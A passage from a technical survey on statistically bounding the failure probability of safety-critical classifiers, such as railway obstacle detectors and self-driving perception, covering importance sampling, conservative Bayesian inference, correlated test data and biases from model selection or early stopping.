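$$p = \sum_{i} \mathrm{Op}_i\, \lambda_i$$

where $\mathrm{Op}_i$ is the probability that the next input falls in cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the share of inputs in that cell that the classifier gets wrong. Their main example is a challenge set by the company Siemens Mobility, in which each input is a point in a square and belongs to one of two classes. The calculation has four steps:

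1. Find the smallest distance between two data points of different classes, here 0.004013, and make the cells slightly smaller. Each cell should then contain only one class. A cell width of 0.004 gives 250 × 250 cells.
2. Estimate $\mathrm{Op}_i$ by kernel density estimation, which spreads each data point out into a small hill and adds up the hills.
3. Draw random points in each cell and count how many the classifier gets wrong.
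4. Add up the products, calculate the variance $V$ of the sum, and take the mean plus $1.96\sqrt{V}$ as an upper bound at 97.5% confidence.

The published bounds do not follow from the fourth step. They match the mean plus 1.96 times the variance rather than its square root. The table shows the difference for the three artificial datasets.

| Dataset | Error on test data | Published bound | Bound with the square root |
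|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 0.0180 | 0.0049 | 0.0088 |
| Sparse data | 0.0800 | 0.0083 | 0.0156 |
| Dense data | 0.0079 | 0.0053 | 0.0080 |

Even after the correction, two of the bounds are far below the error that Dong and colleagues measured on test data. They attribute the low estimates to the classifiers' robustness, since the classifiers rarely change their answer within a cell. But much of the gap may come from how the method treats cells without labelled data. It takes the classifier's most frequent answer in such a cell as the correct one, so a cell in which the classifier is always wrong counts as free of errors.

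The method rests on seven stated assumptions. The data must represent the operational profile, each cell must contain a single class, and inputs must be spread evenly within it. The classifier must also do better than guessing in every cell, which rules out exactly the regions a safety assessor worries about. The estimates for different cells must be independent. Dong and colleagues concede that this is hard to justify, and it is clearly false in the Siemens example. The hills in step 2 have a width of 0.2, so a single data point affects the estimated probability of thousands of cells. Ignoring this dependence can make the variance much too small.

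Images have too many dimensions for a complete set of cells, so Dong and colleagues compress each one into 8 or 16 numbers, estimate the operational profile in that smaller space, and test the surroundings of randomly selected images. They assume that this random selection is the main source of uncertainty and leave out the errors in the other estimates. On handwritten digits, a few images had most of the weight, which made the bound loose and unstable.

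They describe the method as enlarging the test set with new cases around each original image. These show whether small disturbances change the classifier's answer, which an ordinary test does not. But as evidence about the failure rate in use, variations on one image are no more independent than successive video frames. The cell estimates are most useful for finding weak regions and comparing classifiers. A safety argument can include them alongside a bound from an independent test.

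### Testing a network by equivalence classes

Peleska, Brüning and colleagues at the University of Bremen (2023) use the network's internal structure in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They study cameras that detect obstacles for driverless freight trains. The system combines several independent channels, so they consider an error probability of 0.04 acceptable for a single network.

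They first calculate that an ordinary random test needs 367,702 images to estimate an error probability near 0.04 with a margin of 0.001 at 99.9% confidence. They object that people choose images by human categories, such as fallen trees and cars, which may not correspond to how the network reaches its answers. A test could then leave parts of the network unexamined without anyone noticing.

The developers therefore group images into equivalence classes. Two images belong to the same class if a chain of straight lines in the space of all images connects them and the network's classification stays the same along the whole chain. An algorithm finds these classes from the training and validation data. Some consist of missed obstacles and others of false alarms. The developers then test the network on several large batches of random images, each of which must include at least one image from every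 known class.

Peleska and colleagues illustrate the method with invented figures because no public collection of real railway obstacles existed at the time. They assume ten types of obstacle, with at most two on the track at once, which gives 55 combinations. With three classes of misses and three of false alarms for each combination, there are 330 error classes. If misses and false alarms each make up 2% of the images, each class has a probability of about 0.00012. It then takes 52,617 random images on average to encounter every class. They choose batches of 90,000 to be safe and use five of them, or 450,000 images. From the variation between batches, they calculate an upper limit of 0.0209 at 99.9% confidence.

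This method does not tighten the bound. A count of 9,000 misses in 450,000 images gives a Clopper-Pearson bound of 0.0206 at the same confidence, without batches or classes. Peleska and colleagues say the method needs a similar number of images to the ordinary test, but the two calculations assume different error rates. At a rate of 2%, the ordinary test would need only about 188,000 images. The 2% is a share of all images, and only half of them show an obstacle, so the network in the example misses 4% of obstacles.

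The extra images provide evidence of coverage. The Clopper-Pearson bound does not need this evidence if the images are independent draws from the operational profile. In practice, developers collect images by hand or generate them artificially, so gaps are likely. A class that appears in the training data but never in the test would be a useful warning of such a gap.

Developers can also use the classes to estimate how likely undiscovered classes are. Peleska and colleagues add an imaginary class to a simulation of the test and lower its probability until a batch contains no images from it. They conclude that any undiscovered class has a probability of at most 1 in 100,000. A simpler calculation bounds the total probability of all undiscovered classes. If the developers fix the list of classes before the test, and none of the 450,000 images falls outside it, the Clopper-Pearson bound on this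 total is about 1.5 in 100,000 at 99.9% confidence. Adding this to the bound on misses allows for the possibility that the network misses every obstacle in the undiscovered classes. The calculation still covers only the kinds of scene from which the test images came.

### Importance sampling for rare failures

When failures are rare, most test cases reveal nothing new. Importance sampling draws test cases from a different distribution $q$, which contains more of the difficult ones, and then corrects for this with weights. As *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes it, the estimate is a weighted average:

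$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\, I(x_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{\mathrm{Op}(x)}{q(x)}$$

Suppose a tenth of the obstacles occur at night, but the developers test 1,000 night images and 1,000 day images. Each night image gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and each day image a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. If the classifier misses 20 obstacles at night and 1 by day, the estimated miss rate is (20 × 0.2 + 1 × 1.8)/2,000, or 0.0029.

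The best possible $q$ would produce only failures, in proportion to how often they occur in use. Every test would then have the same weight, so the estimate would have no random error. The survey points out that constructing this distribution requires the failure probability that the developers want to know, so practical methods approximate the distribution. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) fits a fast statistical model to a small number of tests and applies importance sampling to that model. The result is an estimate, not an upper bound, and any errors in the model carry over to it.

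The estimate $\hat p$ is unbiased, meaning correct on average, if $q$ gives a positive probability to every input that can occur in use. An upper bound requires more. Weighted results are no longer simple successes and failures, so the Clopper-Pearson formula does not apply to them, as *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) explains. Its solution is to limit the weights to a maximum $W$ and derive a bound from the observed variance of the weighted results. A standard inequality of this type, the empirical Bernstein bound, reads

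$$U = \hat p + \sqrt{\frac{2 \hat V \ln(2/\alpha)}{n}} + \frac{7\, W \ln(2/\alpha)}{3(n-1)}$$

where $\hat V$ is the observed variance. For the 2,000 images, it gives 0.013 at 95% confidence. An ordinary random test of the same size would produce about 6 misses, for which the Clopper-Pearson bound is 0.0059. Importance sampling made the bound worse here, mainly because of the last term.

More test cases shrink that term quickly, so the method can help when a test finds many failures. But after a test without failures, importance sampling alone cannot improve on the rule of three. The weights average 1 over the test distribution, so some inputs must have a weight of at least 1. The test samples these inputs no more often than they occur in use, and they could include undiscovered failures.

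A tighter bound therefore requires some knowledge of where failures cannot occur. Suppose the obstacle classifier never missed anything by day and a tenth of its images were taken at night. Then 600 night images without a miss would limit the night-time miss probability to 0.005 and the overall probability to 0.0005. An ordinary test would need about 6,000 images without a miss to reach the same overall bound. The safety argument would then have to prove that the classifier never misses an obstacle by day.

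#### Failures that the sampling misses

A poorly chosen $q$ can give an estimate that looks precise but is far too low. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove this for a system with two separate failure regions. Suppose a vehicle fails if a normally distributed side wind is more than 4 standard deviations to the right or more than 3 to the left. The true failure probability is about 0.00138, nearly all of it from wind to the left. Testers who know only about the failures on the right might centre their tests 4 standard deviations to the right and get an estimate of about 0.00003, which is 44 times too low. Their tests would include a failure on the left only if a draw fell more than 7 standard deviations from that centre, which happens about once in a trillion draws. The observed variance would also be small, so the testers would have no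 warning of the error.

This $q$ is positive everywhere, so the estimate is technically unbiased, but only because extremely rare test cases have weights of hundreds of millions. Requiring every weight to be at most $W$ prevents this problem, because every kind of input must then appear in the test at least $1/W$ times as often as in use. Developers can guarantee such a limit by drawing a fixed share of the test cases from the operational profile. With a share of one tenth, no weight can exceed 10.

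Another remedy, from Arief and colleagues, is to train a neural network to find a region that contains all failures and some successes, and then estimate the region's probability. This probability is therefore at least the failure probability, and a poor boundary only makes the result more pessimistic. The guarantee depends on a geometric condition called orthogonal monotonicity, under which making any input more extreme never turns a failure into a success. This is plausible for some driving scenarios, where a car ahead that brakes harder is never less dangerous, but not for images, because pixels have no such order.

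Importance sampling also requires knowing how likely each test case is to occur in deployment. A simulator provides this probability because its designers chose the distribution, and developers may know how often a condition such as darkness occurs. But nobody can calculate the probability of an arbitrary photograph. Some developers instead draw test cases from a fixed pool of recorded scenarios, for which they can calculate the weights exactly. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) notes that such a pool need not match deployment conditions. Even a valid bound then applies only to the failure probability in the pool.

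## Combining test results with earlier evidence

A Clopper-Pearson bound uses only the results of one test. Assessors often know more about a classifier, for example from earlier tests, similar products or an analysis of its design. If they state this knowledge as a prior distribution, they can use Bayesian statistics to combine it with the test results and calculate the probability that the classifier meets its limit.

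### Updating a prior distribution

A Beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$ is a convenient prior for the failure probability $p$, because its density is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$. The chance of $k$ failures in $n$ independent tests is proportional to $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two, which gives another Beta distribution, the posterior:

$$\mathrm{Beta}(a,\, b) \;\longrightarrow\; \mathrm{Beta}(a+k,\; b+n-k)$$

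The uniform prior has $a = b = 1$. After 3 misses in 1,000 images, the posterior for the obstacle classifier is Beta(4, 998). The failure probability is then below 0.00773 with 95% probability, while the Clopper-Pearson bound is 0.00774. With a uniform prior, the Bayesian limit always equals the Clopper-Pearson bound for a test with the same number of failures and one more success. Under this posterior, the classifier has only about a 0.2% chance of meeting its limit of 0.0005.

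Other priors can give very different limits. The table shows 95% limits after 1,000 tests. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), is a common default that gives more weight to values near 0 and 1. The optimistic prior, Beta(1, 9999), has an average of 1 in 10,000.

| Method | No failures | 3 failures | 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.0030 | 0.0077 | 0.1170 |
| Uniform prior | 0.0030 | 0.0077 | 0.1169 |
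| Jeffreys prior | 0.0019 | 0.0070 | 0.1165 |
| Optimistic prior | 0.0003 | 0.0007 | 0.0107 |

The choice between the two default priors makes little difference unless failures are rare. The optimistic prior outweighs the test results in every column. Even after the classifier has failed a tenth of the tests, the limit is only about 1%. An assessor might choose this prior only to express an expectation of about 1 failure in 10,000 demands. But it also implies a mere 1 in 22,000 chance that the failure probability is above 0.001, which the assessor may have no reason to believe.

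A strong prior is appropriate if real data support it, such as the hypothetical earlier test with 100 misses in 10,000 images. Starting from a uniform prior, combining that test with the later one, which had 3 misses in 1,000, gives a Beta(104, 10898) posterior with a 95% upper limit of 0.0110. Under this posterior, the failure probability has about a 97% chance of exceeding 0.0077, the Clopper-Pearson bound from the second test alone.

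### Finding the worst prior

Few assessors can justify a complete prior distribution. Bishop and colleagues note that it is hard to get even one or two points on it from an expert. Conservative Bayesian inference, which grew out of their work, requires only such points. It gives the lowest posterior confidence that could result from any prior consistent with them.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove a theorem for an assessor with two beliefs. One is a confidence $\theta$ that the system meets an engineering goal $g$, which is stricter than the limit $p_{\max}$. The other is that the failure probability cannot be below some very small value $p_{\min}$. For the obstacle classifier, suppose the assessor is 90% confident that it misses at most 1 obstacle in 10,000, while the limit is 5 in 10,000. The proof finds the worst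 prior in three steps:

1. Replace the prior with three points. The posterior confidence depends only on how well the failure probabilities in three ranges explain the test result: those up to the goal, those between the goal and the limit, and those above the limit. One well-chosen point in each range can stand for all the others in it.
2. Empty the middle range. Values between the goal and the limit count in favour of the claim. The assessor has not said how the remaining 10% is divided between the middle and upper ranges, so the worst prior puts all of it above the limit.
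3. Place the two remaining points. The worst prior puts the 90% on the value up to the goal that makes the test result least likely. It puts the 10% on the value above the limit that makes the result most likely.

A test without failures is less likely the higher the failure probability. The 90% therefore belongs at the goal itself, 0.0001, and the 10% just above the limit, 0.0005. After $n$ tests without a failure, the confidence that the classifier meets its limit is at least

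$$\frac{\theta\,(1-g)^n}{\theta\,(1-g)^n + (1-\theta)\,(1-p_{\max})^n}$$

With 1,868 tests, the two terms are 0.9 × 0.830 = 0.747 and 0.1 × 0.393 = 0.039, so the confidence is 0.747/0.786, or 95%. The number of tests depends heavily on the prior confidence:

| Prior confidence in the goal | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 12,851 |
| 50% | 7,359 |
| 90% | 1,868 |
| None stated (Clopper-Pearson) | 5,990 |

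The prior belief reduces the number of tests only if the assessor's confidence in the goal is above about 63%. If that confidence is 95% or more, the formula requires no tests.

Zhao and colleagues applied the theorem to fatal accidents with self-driving cars. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a car is at least this safe. An assessor who is 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million, but one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

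### What one failure does

A single failure can reverse this advantage. A nearly perfect classifier would be very unlikely to fail at all in a few thousand tests, so the worst prior now puts the 90% on $p_{\min}$, the lowest possible failure probability. This value then largely determines the result. If $p_{\min}$ is 1 in a million, the obstacle classifier needs 13,950 tests with one failure, compared with about 9,500 for Clopper-Pearson. If $p_{\min}$ is 1 in a billion, the classifier needs about 27,700. If the assessor does not rule out a failure probability of zero, the worst-case confidence falls to zero and further testing cannot raise it.

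In the self-driving example, Zhao and colleagues calculate that showing a fatality rate below 0.412 per 100 million miles takes 3.88 billion miles of driving if one person dies, even with 90% prior confidence. With either a uniform prior or the Clopper-Pearson method, it takes 1.15 billion miles. Their table also gives a "classical" figure of 243 million miles, but this is only the distance over which one death would be expected at that rate.

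The method is also conservative only for the claim it was designed for. The worst prior for a failure-free test puts 10% probability just above the limit, which gives an average failure probability of 0.00014 before testing. For the chance of failure on the next demand, the worst case before testing puts that 10% on a classifier that always fails, which gives an average of 0.10. An engineer who wants to estimate that chance therefore needs a different worst prior. Zhao and colleagues show that using the wrong one gives overly optimistic results.

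Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measured how much a complete prior adds to the beliefs it is based on. They took the uniform prior and kept only the probabilities it gives to three ranges of failure probability, with boundaries at 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. They then calculated how many demands must be tested to show a 99% probability that the software will handle its next 46 demands correctly. If no failures occur, the full uniform prior requires 4,602 demands, while the worst prior with the same three probabilities requires 46,861. With one failure, the numbers are 9,229 and 52,320. The uniform prior therefore requires fewer demands mostly because of its exact shape, which an assessor would struggle to defend.

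### Logs that omit the type of failure

A vehicle's log may record that a classifier failed without recording whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that conservative Bayesian inference from such logs can give too much confidence.

Their example is a safety monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In each classification, the monitor intervenes unnecessarily (a false positive) with probability $P$ and fails to intervene when it should (a false negative) with probability $Q$. The claim concerns the total failure probability, $P + Q$. An illustrative log of 50,000 classifications in one type of driving, such as crossing junctions with traffic lights in a city on a dry day, contains two false positives and two false negatives.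 Compiling such a log takes judgment, because once the monitor has braked, analysts must work out what would have happened if it hadn't.

If the log records the types, the probability of a particular sequence with $k_1$ false positives and $k_2$ false negatives is

$$P^{k_1}\, Q^{k_2}\, (1-P-Q)^{\,n-k_1-k_2}$$

If it records only the total $k$, the first two factors become $(P+Q)^k$. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the total failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000, and certain that each type has a probability of at least 1 in a million. For four failures in 50,000 classifications, the theorems then give these worst-case confidences that the total is at most 5 in 10,000:

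| What the assessor knows | Worst-case confidence |
|---|---|
| Four failures of unknown type | 99.3% |
| Two of each type | 99.3% |
| Three of one type and one of the other | 98.5% |
| Four of the same type | 6.6% |

For the log in the example, the types of failure make no difference. But four false positives and no false negatives would leave almost no support for the claim. The assessor's beliefs allow for a good monitor whose failures are nearly all false negatives. Such a monitor would have produced about five false negatives in 50,000 classifications and almost certainly no false positives. The opposite pattern would be strong evidence that the monitor is not the good one the assessor had in mind. A log without types would not contain this evidence, so the assessor would report 99.3%.

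Salako and Muhammad prove that when the types of the failures are unknown, an assessor can safely repeat the calculation for every possible combination of types and use the lowest result. For four such failures, that result is 6.6%. Choosing the worst prior does not account for the unknown types, because the guarantee covers only the data that the assessor puts into the calculation.

Their own numerical results use far stricter targets. The assessor is 90% confident that the monitor fails at most 1.09 times in 10 billion classifications. If no failures occur, the number of classifications needed is the same whether or not failures are divided into types. If the monitor instead fails once after about 900 billion successes, an assessor who doesn't know the type of failure would need about 9 billion further successes to restore 95% confidence in the original claim. One who does know it would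 need about 10 trillion, roughly a thousand times as many. No number of successes would be enough if the assessor had set a minimum only for the total failure probability and not for each type, because the assessor's beliefs would then allow for a good monitor that can never make the type of error that occurred.

### Evidence from before a software change

Developers update classifiers often, and under a strict reading of the statistics they would have to restart testing each time. But regulators in several industries accept arguments that draw on an earlier version. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, give "proven in use" and "globally at least equivalent" as examples.

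The simplest case is a repair after a failed test. Suppose a plan requires 4,602 demands without a failure, and the program fails during the test. Its developers could fix the fault and start again from zero, but a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright shows that it is more cautious to keep the old results, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing. With a uniform prior, this takes 9,229 demands in total, whereas starting again takes at most 9,204, even if the failure came on the last demand.

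For larger changes, Zhao and colleagues add a belief that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, held with confidence $\phi$. In their driving example, the old version has covered 69 million miles without a death, just enough to show that it is as safe as a human driver. The new version then needs the following distances without a death:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed |
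|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | More than 170 million |

At 80%, the new version needs more than twice as many miles as the old one did. The old version's assessment started from 90% confidence that it met a very strict goal, while the new version's starts only from the weaker belief that it is probably no worse than the old one.

Under these assumptions, a better record for the old version can even reduce confidence in the new one. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, attribute this to the worst prior, which includes the possibility that the old version is almost perfect while the new one's failure probability is just above its limit. Millions of trips without an accident make it more probable that the old version is almost perfect, and so make this combination more probable too. In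 one of their examples, confidence in the new version peaks after about 500 million successful demands on the old one and then declines.

A stronger belief, called "unconditional improvement", removes this effect. It holds that, with confidence $\phi$, the new version is at least as safe as the old one, however safe the old one is. As the old version's record grows, the worst-case confidence in the new version approaches $\phi$ before any new tests. New tests can raise it further, by the same formula as for a single system with $\phi$ in place of $\theta$. With $\phi$ at 90%, the obstacle classifier would again need 1,868 failure-free tests for 95% confidence.

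This belief is easiest to defend when the change can only prevent failures. Suppose the developers add a second detector that can make the vehicle brake but can't stop the first one from doing so. The new system then misses an obstacle only if the old one would also have missed it, barring a mistake in the design. The argument doesn't cover false alarms, which the second detector can only increase. It also doesn't cover a retrained network, which may miss obstacles that the old network detected.

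Test drivers of self-driving cars have had to take over less and less often over many versions, but Zhao and colleagues warn against inferring from this trend that the latest version is safe. Any update can make a system worse, and a forecast based on earlier versions would not reveal this until the new one failed. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024), in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, find that the old version's record helps most while there is little experience with the new one. How much it helps depends on how strongly analysis shows that the change did no harm.

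### Where the beliefs come from

Frequentist statisticians object that all these results depend on someone's opinion. Nobody can check a prior confidence of 90% the way they can recount the failures in a test, and a developer who wants to sell a product has a reason to state a high number.

*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) suggests deriving the number for neural networks from formal verification. A verification tool can prove that a network gives the same answer for every input within a certain distance of a data point. If the network classifies the data points correctly and these regions cover 99.9% of the operational profile, the failure probability is at most 0.001. This assumes that the tool works properly and that all inputs in a region have the same correct answer. The assessor's confidence in these assumptions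 becomes $\theta$.

Zhao and colleagues' illustration has a single input dimension, where verified regions can cover most of the range. For camera images, verified regions around the available data would leave nearly all possible inputs uncovered. Someone must still judge how far to trust the assumptions, which Zhao and colleagues list as an open problem. They also have no established way to convert other development work, such as careful data collection, into a number.

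An assessor can also use less formal sources, such as the share of similar systems, developed and checked in the same way, that met their goals. Salako and Muhammad point to structured interviews with experts, which an American study of nuclear risks used when data were lacking. They suggest estimating the lowest possible failure probability from the best results on public benchmarks, where even leading pedestrian detectors make errors. Such evidence rarely gives one exact number, so they recommend repeating the calculation with other plausible values.

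Bayesians reply that assessors rely on prior beliefs anyway. British regulators accepted a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 for the protection software at Sizewell B because of the quality of its development and extensive analysis of the code. According to Bishop and colleagues, the statistically representative tests that supported this figure were run only after the reactor was licensed. Nobody had stated how confident the regulators were or needed to be, so nobody could challenge the figure. A Clopper-Pearson bound would not have settled how confident they should be, since it does not give the probability that a particular system's failure probability lies below the bound.

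This is a good argument for stating prior beliefs, but it does not make them correct. The objection is most serious when the prior belief replaces most of the tests. For the obstacle classifier, 90% confidence in the engineering goal replaces more than 4,000 of the 5,990 tests. The assessor should therefore record the beliefs and the evidence for them before testing, and report the Clopper-Pearson bound alongside the Bayesian result. A reviewer who would accept only 50% confidence in the engineering goal can then see that 1,868 tests are not enough.

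## Checking that the test data support the bound

A correctly calculated bound can still be far too low. The calculations assume that the test cases are independent draws from the operational profile, that the labels are right, and that nobody used the test results to choose the classifier or the length of the test. The failure count alone rarely shows whether these assumptions hold, so an assessor has to ask how the developers collected and used the data.

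### Many frames from few scenes

Suppose the developers test the obstacle classifier on 10,000 video frames, 100 from each of 100 scenes, and it misses nothing. If the frames were independent, the 95% bound would be 0.0003. But frames from the same scene show the same obstacle in the same light, so the classifier tends to get all of them right or all of them wrong. If it always did so, the test would amount to 100 trials, and the bound would be 0.0295, about a hundred times higher.

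Most cases lie between these extremes. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the results for two frames of the same scene. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), a study of repeated sampling from language models, proves the standard formula for a group of equally correlated yes-or-no results. For $n$ frames in scenes of $m$ frames each, it gives an effective sample size of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

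This is the number of independent frames that would estimate the failure rate equally precisely.

| Correlation within a scene | Effective sample size of 10,000 frames |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 5,025 |
| 0.1 | 917 |
| 0.5 | 198 |
| 0.9 | 111 |
| 1 | 100 |

Longer recordings of the same scenes hardly increase the effective sample size. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) rearranges the formula for a single group and finds that the group's effective size cannot exceed $1/\rho$. With a correlation $\rho$ of 0.5, a scene counts for at most two independent frames. A limit of 0.0005 requires 5,990 obstacles tested without failure, so reaching that effective sample size would take about 3,000 scenes.

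Even then, the developers should not put the effective sample size into the formula for failure-free tests. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) shows that this size measures only the precision of an average and does not determine the chance of seeing no failures. Its example can be applied to a classifier that misses a tenth of all frames, with a correlation of 0.1 within a scene. An endless recording of one scene then has an effective size of 10, for which the formula gives a 35% chance of no misses. The true chance depends on how the miss rate varies between scenes, even when the average and the correlation stay the same. If the classifier misses 19% of frames in about half the scenes and none in the others, the chance is 47%. If its miss rate varies smoothly between scenes and is never zero, a long enough recording always contains a miss.

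A safer method is to count scenes. The developers mark a scene as failed if the classifier misses the obstacle in any frame. The probability of a failed scene is at least as high as that of a missed frame, so if the scenes are independent and equally long, a Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the probability of a failed scene also holds for the probability of a missed frame.

Dependence shows up as clusters of misses. If the classifier misses 30 of the 10,000 frames, independent misses would fall in about 26 different scenes. If all 30 fall in two scenes, the frames are clearly dependent. Counting frames would then give a bound of 0.0041, while counting scenes gives 0.0616. The scene-based bound is too high for frames because it treats a scene with 15 missed frames as if every frame had been missed. But the vehicle usually needs only to detect each obstacle in time, so the developers can treat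 each encounter as one demand and count it as failed only if the vehicle would have reacted too late.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons why failures cluster. Inputs can drift into a region where the software fails and stay there, conditions can become steadily harder, or one failure can corrupt the program's memory. Their model's two parameters are the overall failure probability $X$ and the probability $\Lambda$ that one failure is followed by another. The chance of a failure after a success is then $X(1-\Lambda)/(1-X)$. Suppose a classifier misses 1 frame in 1,000, but each run of misses lasts 100 frames on average, so that $\Lambda$ is 0.99. It has a 90% chance of missing none of 10,000 successive frames. With independent misses, that chance would be about 1 in 22,000.

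Salako and Zhao extend conservative Bayesian inference to cases where the assessor doubts that test outcomes are independent. In some of their scenarios, a test without failures gives less confidence than one with a few. This can happen because isolated failures are evidence that failures don't cluster, whereas a test without failures may have missed a cluster. Salako and Zhao also find that assuming independence is sometimes harmless, and that an assessor with too little initial confidence can lose confidence as successes accumulate.

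Pai accepts the assumption of independence for setting a requirement but not for verifying that the requirement is met. About 2,200 approaches to a sign, with 12 images each, would supply the 26,393 test images he calculates are needed, but far fewer independent images.

### Proper covers

Scenes do not always have clear boundaries. *Single-Valued Risk Estimation for Segmentation and Regression Software with Dependent Data* (Günther, Vollmer and Liggesmeyer, 2025) handles more general kinds of dependence with "proper covers" of a dependency graph. Each test case is a point in the graph, and a line joins any two cases that may be dependent. A proper cover sorts the cases into sets that contain no joined pair, so the cases within each set are independent. *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence* (Zhang and Amini, 2022) describes dependency graphs in detail.

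In the example, one set can hold the first frame of every scene, another the second frame, and so on, which makes 100 sets of 100 independent frames. If $\chi$ is the number of sets and $k$ the number of failures, an inequality by Janson gives the upper bound

$$U = \frac{k}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\chi \ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

This is Hoeffding's bound with $n/\chi$ cases instead of $n$. For 100 scenes without a miss, it gives 0.122, four times the bound from counting scenes. Janson also proved a version that accounts for the variance, which *Concentration Inequalities in Locally Dependent Spaces* (2012) recommends when the variance is small, as it is for rare failures.

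Covers are useful because they are flexible. For example, in one continuous recording of 10,000 frames, frames might be dependent whenever they are fewer than 50 apart. Taking every 50th frame, starting from each of the first 50 in turn, gives 50 sets, so the 10,000 frames count as 200. *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data* (2009) notes that finding the smallest number of sets is computationally hard in general. Any proper cover gives a valid bound, however, and Zhang and Amini point out that the number of sets needed is never more than one plus the largest number of lines meeting at any one point.

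Günther and colleagues apply covers to segmentation, which labels each pixel of an image, and to regression, which predicts a quantity such as a distance. Their method, like Günther and Liggesmeyer's earlier one, balances the bound against the remaining doubt to produce a single number that engineers can use in conventional risk calculations.

The developers must still justify the graph, in which lines join dependent test cases. Zhang and Amini consider it easier to say which cases are dependent than to measure how strongly. But a missing line can make the bound too low. For example, 100 scenes from one afternoon's drive may need lines between them because they share the same weather, streets and camera lens.

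### Picking the best of 20 models

A test set also loses its value if the developers use it to choose a model. Suppose they test 20 models on the same 1,000 images and report the one with the fewest misses, and that every model has a true failure probability of 0.005. A single model has a 4% chance of getting a 95% upper bound below 0.005. For the best of 20, the chance would be 56% if the models missed images independently. They will probably miss many of the same images, which lowers this chance by an unknown amount.

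As with the score bins, the developers divide the permitted 5% among the 20 bounds, which leaves 0.25% for each. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* stresses that this union correction does not require independence.

| Misses by the chosen model in 1,000 images | Uncorrected 95% bound | Corrected for 20 models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0030 | 0.0060 |
| 1 | 0.0047 | 0.0082 |

For a limit of 0.0005, the correction for choosing among models doubles the number of failure-free tests needed from 5,990 to 11,980. Choosing the model on separate data and testing only that model usually takes less data. The same applies to choosing among 20 thresholds.

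The correction covers only models that the developers finalized before the test. If they study the missed images and retrain, the new model has in effect learned from the test set, and they need fresh images to test it. An assessor cannot detect such reuse from the final result, so they need a record of every evaluation on the test set. They can also check whether the chosen model does clearly worse on new data, which would suggest reuse.

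### Stopping when the results look good

Developers can also bias a test by choosing when to end it. Under each of the four plans calculated earlier for a limit of 1 in 1,000, which permit between zero and three failures, a classifier with a failure probability of exactly 0.001 has a 5% chance of passing. If the developers continue the test under the next plan each time the classifier doesn't pass, its overall chance of passing rises to about 11%. An assessor should be suspicious of a test that had no planned length and ended just after the bound fell below the limit.

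If the developers want to look at the results ten times, they can fix the ten points in advance and allow each bound a 0.5% chance of being wrong. For a limit of 0.0005, this requires about 10,600 cases without a failure instead of 5,990.

Other bounds remain valid however often the developers look. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) spreads the permitted error $\delta$ over all sample sizes, giving each size $n$ a share

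$$\delta_n = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

The method assigns each sample size $n$ a share $\delta_n$ of the allowed error probability $\delta$, and these shares add up to $\delta$. After $n$ cases, the upper bound on the failure probability is the observed failure rate plus $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta_n)/(2n)}$. The developers may stop testing at any time, but because the method uses Hoeffding's inequality, the 95% bound is still 0.034 after 10,000 cases without a failure.

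*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a narrower margin, $\sqrt{\ln(2\log_2(2n)/\delta)/(2n)}$, but this margin does not provide the stated guarantee. It allows an error probability of $\delta$ at one case, $\delta/2$ at two, $\delta/3$ at four and so on, and these probabilities sum to infinity. If the true failure probability is one half, the observed rate is certain to fall outside the margin eventually.

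A betting test is much better for rare failures. The developers start with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bet against the hypothesis that the failure probability is 0.0005 or higher. If they expect a true value of about 0.0001, each detected obstacle multiplies their wealth by 0.9999/0.9995, and each miss multiplies it by 0.0001/0.0005, or one fifth. If the hypothesis is true, the wealth does not grow on average. Ville's inequality, which *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes as the formal guarantee behind such monitoring, then implies that the wealth has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. As soon as the wealth reaches 20, the developers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.0005.

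| Misses | Obstacles needed with a fixed plan | Obstacles needed with the betting test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,990 | 7,488 |
| 1 | about 9,500 | 11,511 |

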